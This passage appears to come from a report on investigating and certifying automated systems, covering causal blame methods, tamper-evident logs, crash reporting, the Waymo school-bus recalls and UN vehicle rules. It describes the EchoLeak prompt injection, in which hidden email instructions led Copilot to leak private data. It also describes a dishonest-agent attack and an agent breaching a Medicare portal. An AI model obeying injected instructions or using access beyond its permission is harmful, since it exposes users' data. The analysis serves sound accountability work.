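The better measure gives the right answer here, but it can fail too. In about one run in ten, D's random draw makes it do the opposite of B. Suppose B was 1 and D was 0, so the harm was 0.5. If we redraw B and it comes out as 0, D becomes 1 and the harm is still 0.5. The harm is also unchanged if B comes out as 1 again, so the measure gives B an effect of exactly zero. Yet if we hold D at 0 and change only B, the harm drops to 0. B did affect the harm, but its direct influence and its influence through D cancelled out.

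B and D cancel exactly only if they count equally. If B counted for 60% of the harm and D for 40%, the better measure would give B an effect of −0.1 in that run. Holding D fixed would give −0.3, so the better measure would still greatly understate B's importance.

A step can also score zero because redoing it never changes the result. If D always copied B, redoing D would produce the same action every time, so D would score zero even though it carried out the harmful act. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often a redone step changes before interpreting its score.

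Valid methods can identify different causes for the same failure. Shah's earlier rule selects the last step that still has a detectable effect. In 60 simulated runs, it selected D every time, while Mahale's measure selected B in 52. Shah's rule identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and Mahale's measure identifies the choice that made the difference. Both are reasonable definitions of a cause, so a company that reports a cause should say which definition it used.

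The log therefore has to include the random draws, which a plain transcript of an agent's prompts and replies leaves out. Exact reruns also need the same model, the same tools and a controlled server. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, found that handling several requests at once can slightly change a model's calculations, so they rerun incidents one at a time on an otherwise idle machine. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't arrange this, and it can't rerun the incident at all if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

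Mahale's chain is a toy example, and the planned test on a working system did not take place because no system was available. But the measure gave misleading results even on four steps with known causes, so it needs careful checking before anyone uses it to assign blame in a real case.

### Asking a language model to find the culprit

A cheaper method is to give the log to a language model and ask it what went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed runs by teams of software agents. Du and Chen report that the best such methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. An engineer needs to know the step to repair the fault, and these methods would usually have identified the wrong one.

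Those scores predate today's models, which may well do better. Other researchers have trained models on faults they inserted deliberately, or checked a suspected step by replaying the run. Du and Chen report that their system, Audita, cut the error of a language-model judge to about a third on teams of agents solving school maths problems.

The question itself is flawed because it assumes a single culprit, and a stronger model would not fix that. The van's dirty lens and weak detector could each have been enough to cause the crash. Some accidents are nobody's fault, but when Du and Chen included such cases in their tests, the language-model judges always assigned blame.

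### Logs that someone has a reason to alter

Engineers usually keep logs to find bugs, and few people have a reason to forge entries in a log used only for that. After an injury, though, the company that holds the log may have the most to lose from it. In the Key Largo case, the parties fought over whether Tesla had hidden crash data or merely mishandled it. The same kind of dispute can arise over the contents of a log that nobody can verify.

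The draft specification for the ethical black box gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but it is non-cryptographic, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new code to match.

Audita offers stronger protection. Every message between the software agents, robots and human supervisors carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each message also lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect the sender intends. At regular intervals, the recorder calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the recent messages and links it to the previous fingerprint. Changing an old message would alter the fingerprint that covers it and break every later link. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator hold copies of the fingerprints, so none can rewrite the log without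 the others noticing. If somebody deletes a message, the gap shows up as missing evidence, and Audita reports a wider range of uncertainty.

Audita then uses the verified messages to assign responsibility. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident, then reruns the incident without each remaining command to check whether the harm still occurs. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a score of one half. In the cases that Du and Chen study, this scoring matches the legal test under which two fires that merge are both causes. Failing to send a required stop command can also count as a cause.

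The guarantees depend on three assumptions: engineers can rerun the system exactly, all influence passes through the recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. The delivery van would break the second assumption, because salt on a lens affects the system without passing through a recorded message. A signature also proves only who sent a message and that nobody changed it later, so a faulty camera can still sign a false reading.

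Du and Chen describe an attack in which a dishonest agent sends a harmful command whenever it receives a message from an innocent agent. The harm would not have happened without the innocent agent's message, so that message is a cause, and every signature is valid. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if it both caused the harm and breached a duty registered in advance. This protects agents that follow the rules, but a company could shape later verdicts by registering few duties for its own machines.

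Audita was tested on simulated incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. Its assignments of responsibility exactly matched the correct answers and did not change after attempted forgery. Du and Chen built the benchmark and set the correct answers, so the results show only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Assigning responsibility would be harder in a warehouse where workers shout instructions across the floor.

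### Who may read the log, and who pays for it

A secure log helps an injured person only if they can obtain it. The UN rules should make access easier in some respects. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes protection against manipulation, standard formats and a duty on the manufacturer to explain how to interpret the data. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the data retrievable through a publicly documented connection, whether they are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. With such a connection, the Key Largo plaintiffs might not have needed an expert to recover data from the car's computer.

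People who can read the data may not be allowed to. In comments to the US regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the draft gave access to "authorized entities" without saying who they were or what legal process they had to follow. It also objected to showing some of the data, including locations, on the car's own screen. This worry is reasonable, because a log that helps explain a crash can also show anyone who borrows the car where its owner has been. The guidance would let people see on the vehicle's display when the automation was on, but would restrict access to the times if data protection law required it.

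Storage also costs money. CLEPA warns that excessive data retention would raise cloud storage bills and complicate vehicle design, though it gives no figures. The Alliance notes that, according to the draft global rule itself, data on costs are lacking. Saving detailed data only around a trigger keeps the cost down, but it leaves investigators little data from the hours before a crash, when a sensor may have been slowly getting worse.

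The Alliance also objects that American courts could order companies to hand over all these records, creating an "unprecedented legal burden". It asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. This concern has some merit for the analyses, because engineers who expect their doubts to be read out in court may stop writing them down. It is a poor argument for withholding the log itself, which records what the machine did and doesn't depend on anyone's candour.

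The Alliance nevertheless urged the United States to vote for the global rule. But the rule does not automatically change American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations. An American crash victim may still have to rely on the company's cooperation, a court order or a computer that survives the crash.

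## Who investigates a failure, and for what purpose?

Investigators look for different things in a log depending on why they are reading it, and one crash can lead to four different inquiries.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Powers | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own review | Find and fix the fault, and protect the company | Full access to its own code, logs and staff | Whatever the company publishes or the law makes it file |
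| Regulator's defect investigation | Decide whether the product needs a recall | Can demand records, fine companies and order recalls | Letters, filings and decisions, minus trade secrets |
| Independent no-blame investigation | Explain the accident and prevent another | Can demand evidence, but can only recommend changes | A full report, often more than a year later |
| Court case | Decide who must pay, or whom to punish | Can order disclosure and hear witnesses under oath | Evidence heard at trial, but often little after a settlement |

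These inquiries can reach different conclusions from the same facts without any of them being wrong. After the delivery van's crash, a no-blame investigator could list the dirty lens, the weak detector and the supervisor's workload of twelve vehicles as contributing factors. A court would have to decide which of those failings breached a legal duty to the woman.

### The aviation model

No-blame investigation comes mainly from aviation, where the first national agency for it dates from 1915. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, want similar investigations for robots. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what would stop it happening again. They combine recorder data with documents and interviews. They examine every layer of protection, from alarms and training up to regulation, because accidents tend to happen when weaknesses in several layers coincide.

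Most of this work concerns small events. Airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of their own investigations a year, many of them into near misses. Staff in England's health service report over 2 million safety incidents a year, and about one in forty causes moderate or worse harm.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her assistance robot doesn't call for help. The investigators draw a graph of causes and check each link with the but-for test that courts use. They find that the robot did not cause the fall. It was probably too far away to hear her, repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and it had lost connection to the flat's wireless hub. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it worked through the same hub, so it would not have helped.

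Strictly speaking, the damaged sensors made no difference either, because the robot could not have raised the alarm without the hub. A court might therefore stop considering them. A safety investigator wants both faults fixed, since the hub may be working next time. The team recommends a backup connection, fault alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose, and no further use of disinfectant.

A safety investigation depends on people talking freely. Under European aviation law, investigators collect information to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, although a court or other authority can sometimes allow those uses. Airlines also commonly keep their safety teams' findings from line managers.

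American law protects less, but Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code does bar any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. One reason is that jurors might defer to a federal agency's opinion that nobody had cross-examined. Another is that the board relies on companies for technical help, and they would be warier of helping if its conclusions could decide a lawsuit against them. The board lets companies join an investigation as parties, but not people who represent claimants or insurers.

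Litigants in a civil suit cannot use the board's own report, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. In a suit over the Tempe crash, a jury could have seen the timings from Uber's driving log but not the board's finding about Uber's safety culture. Elaine Herzberg's family would have needed their own expert to testify about that culture. The statutory bar does not mention criminal trials, so a safety driver who fears prosecution has little reason to rely on it.

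Britain plans something similar under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The transport secretary will appoint inspectors to identify and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, but not to establish blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. Their remit covers vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, so a test car like Uber's could fall outside it.

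### What companies must report

An investigator first has to hear about the failure. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
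| Within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deployment or a tow-away | The same, except for tow-aways |
| By the 15th of the following month | Less serious crashes, mainly those with more than $1,000 of property damage | Nothing |

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and an unverified news story or legal claim counts as notice. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise paid far less than that maximum for an incomplete report filed under an earlier version of the reporting rules.

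The resulting data are hard for outsiders to use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how far their vehicles travel, so a high crash count may only mean a large fleet. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars may never learn of some crashes, because the cars are privately owned and may send back little data. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential two of the details outsiders would most like to know, the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions.

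In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticises the amended order for dropping Level 2 crashes whose only reporting trigger was a tow-away. The rules may change again. In May, Consumer Reports (2026) responded to a proposal to extend and modify the reporting.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm but different products. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems and leaves out driverless cars, for which the new UN rules will require monitoring in service. A provider must tell national authorities about a serious incident, which can be a death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable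 likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the developer of the delivery van's detector retrained it the day after the crash and kept no copy, nobody could test the version that mislabelled the woman. The rule could delay an urgent repair, although telling the authorities is enough to satisfy it. Its wording concerns investigations, so it may not cover an emergency patch at all. A careful company would archive the old version before doing anything else.

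Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, before the Act's logging duties begin, so it has the same timing problem as the right to an explanation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) states that the logging duties do not start until August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driverless taxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and cited a media report as the reason, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The crash-reporting order did not cover the incident, because it defines a crash as a physical impact and the car had not hit anything.

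Waymo's own review was already under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company's cars have features to stop them getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. The features had not caused this problem before the release. Developers can miss this kind of interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method if they retest only the part they changed.

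Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the stop arm. Engineers identified the fault in October. An internal committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it would file a recall. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district of a fix, according to The Robot Report.

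On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. It would not suspend service around schools because it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated, so no car had to go to a workshop. Its practical effect was to put Waymo's explanation on the public record, where NHTSA could check it against later events.

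Later events did not fit the explanation very well. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles also passed the bus. No crash occurred.

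The January failure looks like a different fault with the same result. The November fix stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but in January the car moved off after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. A no-blame investigator would look beyond that mistake and ask how clearly the assistant could see the bus, how long they had to answer, and why one mistaken "no" was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. The NTSB has made Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation, and its preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

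On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet found that the remedy failed.

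Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations when Austin alone had documented 19 violations. Austin's school district knew about these largely because its buses carry cameras. Without them, Waymo might have been the only party with a record of what its cars did.

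### Rehearsing an investigation

If a care robot injures someone, it is not obvious who should investigate. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that Britain had no accident investigation branch for such robots, and they doubted that the care or workplace regulators had the expertise. Their RoboTIPS project set out to practise investigations by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers acting as victims, witnesses and investigators.

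Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged a workplace accident in Bristol in February 2024 and describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). A warehouse worker, "Paul", wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box falls on his face, and colleagues find him unconscious. Two investigators who knew nothing of the script inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the exoskeleton's ethical black box, which recorded 12 values once a second.

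The investigators worked out that there had been two accidents. In the second, every reading dropped to zero during a lift, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had cut it deliberately. The investigators were much less sure about the first accident. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault the organisers had not planned had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors.

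The investigators recommended a fail-safe so that the exoskeleton could not freeze under load, an alarm for failed muscle sensors, and a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers. They also learned some things about investigating:

- A row of zeros can mean a dead robot or a broken recorder, so the recorder should regularly log a "heartbeat" to show that the robot is powered up and working.
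- They wished they had read the log before the interviews, so that they could have asked sharper questions. But they also thought that starting with the log was risky, since it is persuasive and tells only part of the story.
- They found the data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton expert on the team, which a real investigation normally would.

The exercise tested whether a log and some interviews are enough to find a cause, but it could not show whether people would be honest, because no volunteer risked losing a job or a lawsuit.

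### Investigating a software agent

A software agent leaves no wreckage, so an investigator depends even more on records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries and sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from development, such as poor training data or a badly written standing instruction. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page that contains hostile instructions. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

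They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information. The hostile email was the contextual factor, and the failure of the software around the model to filter it was a system factor. But the public record did not show whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognized that they were not the user's and complied anyway. Those two failures might need different fixes.

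To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues say, an inquiry needs three kinds of material:

- **Activity logs**, with every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including any written reasoning
- **System documentation and access**, including the exact version, a history of changes and, in serious cases, a way to run the model again
- **Tool information**, meaning what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access, and what errors came back

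One proposal is to include the less sensitive items in every incident report and have developers keep the rest for investigators who ask. Investigators should be careful when using a system's written reasoning as evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Investigators may also arrive after the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on attacks against agents, would also log what an agent writes to and reads from its memory, and which agents delegated work to which. An attacker can plant false memories a little at a time, so the damage may appear after the logs of the first steps have been deleted.

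Delay also harms people outside the company. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the best evidence about their own agents but little incentive to share it.

### Candour and evidence

The conflict of interest is greater when a state is under suspicion. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly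 ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. These accounts could all be true, since a person can approve a target without having time to check it. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI contributed, because the organisation under investigation holds the records.

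An independent investigator solves only part of this problem, because the investigator still needs the people who know most to talk. Suppose the van developer's engineers tell an inspector in confidence that they had long worried about pedestrians carrying large boxes. The inspector recommends better training data, which makes pedestrians safer in future. But the woman with the broken leg may never hear about the conversation, even though it is the evidence she needs to show that the developer was careless.

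Without the promise of confidentiality, though, the engineers might have said nothing, and she would be no better off. This is the best argument for protecting what people tell a safety investigator. It doesn't apply to event logs, test results or release approvals, because the company produced them before anyone promised it anything. If giving copies to an inspector made those records secret, a company could hide its most damaging documents by cooperating. The American rule, which shields the board's conclusions and leaves the facts available, is roughly right, but it favours victims who can afford an expert to work out the conclusions again.

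It is hard to measure how much the protection increases candour. Aviation has a long record of openness, but an airliner crash is also almost impossible to hide. An agent's mistake, or a car driving past a school bus that has no camera, may be known only to the company. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability already discourages firms from documenting such incidents fully. Fines can force a company to report a crash that other people saw, but they work less well for a near miss that nobody else knows about. The case for protected reporting is therefore strongest for these near misses, and it also disadvantages victims least there because nobody has been injured yet.

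## What does certification establish, and does the certifier answer?

Certification is a formal decision that a product or its maker meets a set of requirements. A certifier sees the product while it can still be kept off the road, whereas an investigator arrives after a failure. Countries differ in whom they trust to certify.

In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a public authority certifies a new model of car before it goes on sale. Under this system, called type approval, the authority checks one design and declares that it conforms to the rules. The manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it sells matches the approved design, according to a European Commission (2015) text on the UN vehicle agreement behind the system. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can later investigate and order a recall.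 For many medical devices, European law uses a third arrangement, in which a private company paid by the manufacturer does the checking.

If the hypothetical delivery van had type approval, the injured woman's lawyer could find out which official had accepted its detector, and on what evidence. Under self-certification, the lawyer would have only the developer's assurance that the detector was acceptable.

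### The UN rules, step by step

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted regulations on automated driving on 24 June 2026. It voted twice on essentially the same text because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement, is a template that each country may turn into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the United States, Canada and China fall under the 1998 agreement. Both regulations cover Level 3 automation and above, so they would not apply to Tesla's Autopilot as George McGee used it in Key Largo.

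If the van's developer applies for approval under Regulation 185, the authority first looks at the company. The developer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with risks from the first designs until the last van leaves service. Independent auditors check this system periodically. Uber's test programme, which had no safety division, would have struggled at this stage.

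The developer must next make a safety case. This has to describe the van's operating conditions, including the types of road, speed limits, weather, light and traffic. It must also argue, with evidence, that the van poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules state that the van's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that they set no quantitative performance requirements.

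The developer supports its argument with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The authority judges whether the simulator is realistic enough to trust, and may demand a demonstration or further tests. It also runs its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let the assessor choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and test the vehicle at or beyond the edge of its operating conditions. If the van hit something during testing, a proposal from SAE International would require a root-cause analysis. If the driving system had contributed, the developer would have to show, before approval, that it had dealt with the cause.

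If the authority then grants approval, the developer can sell the van without further checks in the other countries that apply the regulation. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the powers that the text gives to approval authorities also belong to the countries that receive a vehicle. Britain answered that they belong only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Mutual recognition avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that a van may hit a pedestrian in a country whose government never examined the vehicle.

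After the launch, the developer must monitor its vans and report safety problems to the authorities in short-term and periodic reports. The guidance sets thresholds for a "critical occurrence", at least one of which depends on whether the vehicle's event data recorder was triggered. Recorders often miss collisions with pedestrians, so authorities will need other thresholds to hear about a crash like the woman's. SAE also proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That is sensible for a sticky indicator, but people could dispute whether problems like Waymo's school-bus violations qualify, since they were numerous but might easily have gone on for months without hurting a child.

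Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Approval therefore establishes that an authority found the company's argument convincing. The motoring federation FIA warns against treating the rules as the "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

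The text also has holes. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements that come with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. A developer could break a rule of the first kind without any assessor having been told to look. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two other papers from October that bear on who answers for a crash:

- Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Such a model gives investigators few intermediate steps to examine, so it is harder to find the root cause of an accident.
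- Britain considered letting a supplier get approval for a driving system on its own, before anyone installs it in a vehicle. This would avoid repeating the same audit for every model of car. However, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it would be unclear which of them was legally responsible.

### When the rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) sent the text of Regulation 185, on driverless vehicles, to member countries on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object. A country can also give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected entry into force about a month away, which was too early.

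The American route is slower and may not end in adoption. A country that votes for a global technical regulation is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it. If it decides that it cannot, it sends the UN forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The difficulty is partly legal, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can run the prescribed test and know whether its car passes. A safety case is an argument that somebody has to judge, and under self-certification nobody has that job before the car goes on sale. The global text allows a "designated assessor" in place of an approval authority, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), but the United States would first have to designate one.

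For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. An American developer may therefore do much of the same work as a European one, but it does not need federal approval of that work before its cars carry passengers. California and some other states do require permits.

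China's representative told the drafting group that the country's national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions.

### Safe enough, according to whom?

American developers already have a private standard for safety cases. UL 4600, published by the standards organisation UL, contains long lists of things to consider when writing a safety case, such as unusual road conditions and the combined risk of the whole vehicle. A vehicle is "safe" under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable, but the safety case itself defines "acceptable", and the standard does not set a required level of safety.

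A critic can attack the definition as well as the evidence, so this is less circular than it sounds. But a company that chooses its own definition has an obvious reason to choose one it can meet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that companies concerned mainly with compliance will interpret any definition in the way that makes compliance cheapest. Philip Koopman is an engineer who helped write UL 4600, so this criticism comes from someone who wants the standard to work.

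Koopman and Widen also object to calling a driverless car safe only because it does less harm on average than human drivers, a test that Waymo and Cruise have both promoted. One objection is that nobody has a good baseline for the comparison. Human crash figures cover old cars, motorways, snow and drunk drivers, while a robotaxi fleet may consist of new cars in one sunny city.

Even a better baseline would leave the objection about who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. With invented figures, a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, 160 of them pedestrians, would go to 500 deaths, 320 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 840 to 180. The additional deaths would be among people on foot, who may never have bought a ride.

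Averages also hide behaviour that we would not accept from a person. One carmaker had to recall its driving system after programming it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study had shown that this prevented rear-end collisions, the carmaker would still have chosen to make its cars break the law. Crash figures also leave out some harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, many of which involved no crash. A car that is unsure how to proceed can block a fire engine by stopping in front of it, because its software treats stopping as safe.

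Koopman and Widen would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which would usually include low average risk, obeying traffic law and not shifting danger onto vulnerable groups. They admit that some constraints could reduce a system's overall benefit, and possibly its net safety. In the invented country, a regulator who banned the technology to protect 160 pedestrians would be accepting 660 extra deaths among other people. That seems too many, though it would be reasonable to make the developer fix the problem with pedestrians before expanding. The proposal does not settle such conflicts, but it requires a safety case to include them. A certifier who sees only an average could approve the system without knowing about the conflict.

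### Approving a model that changes

Approval applies to a particular design, but developers retrain their models every few months. An authority could not keep up with the applications if it re-examined every version, but if it re-examined none, its approval would soon refer to a system that had since been replaced.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this problem by approving planned changes in advance. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release any change that follows the plan without seeking approval again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it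 could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

A similar plan for the van could have allowed its developer to retrain the detector for cyclists, provided that each new version still found at least 93% of people in every lighting condition. Version 2 found 92% under street lights, so it would have needed a new application.

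The plan can only test for problems somebody thought of. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which contained the school-bus fault, could have passed a plan that checked only whether it predicted traffic more accurately.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system do not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance, at the first assessment. The Netherlands has suggested a looser approach for cars, in which authorities would regulate how a company manages its data, training and testing, and would not have to re-approve model updates. This would be quicker, but the FDA's approach has the advantage that the regulator has seen the pass marks.

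Another way to handle uncertainty is to approve a system in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample.

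If the AI made a bad choice for 3% of patients, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no bad choices in the first 100 patients. After 500 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would have the same chance of going unseen. That much evidence is probably enough for acne cream, where mistakes are seldom grave and a patient can stop using it, but it would be far too little for a drug that kills one patient in a thousand when wrongly prescribed. The reviewers also have to notice the errors, and their first 100 approvals may make them less watchful. If Nolla retrained the model after patient 500, it would be safest to start counting again.

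Physician review also affects who answers for a mistake. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription, and the patient could sue that doctor. By the 501st patient, there may be nobody to answer for a mistake except the company and the state that let it proceed.

### When the approval was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a failed approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It has little alternative, because most of the people who understand a new airliner work for the company building it. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

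Boeing had extended MCAS during development so it could act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal conspiracy charge: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine.

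The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, whom prosecutors charged with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, and in 2024 it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The Justice Department then made a new agreement with Boeing worth about $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing paid but no individual was convicted, as in other cases where a large organisation made the decisions.

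The FAA paid the families nothing under these agreements, and suing it would have been difficult. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable for the FAA's decision to spot-check a manufacturer's work, because how to use a limited number of inspectors is a question of policy. But the FAA had to explain itself to Congress, which in 2020 passed a law tightening the agency's supervision of company employees who act for it.

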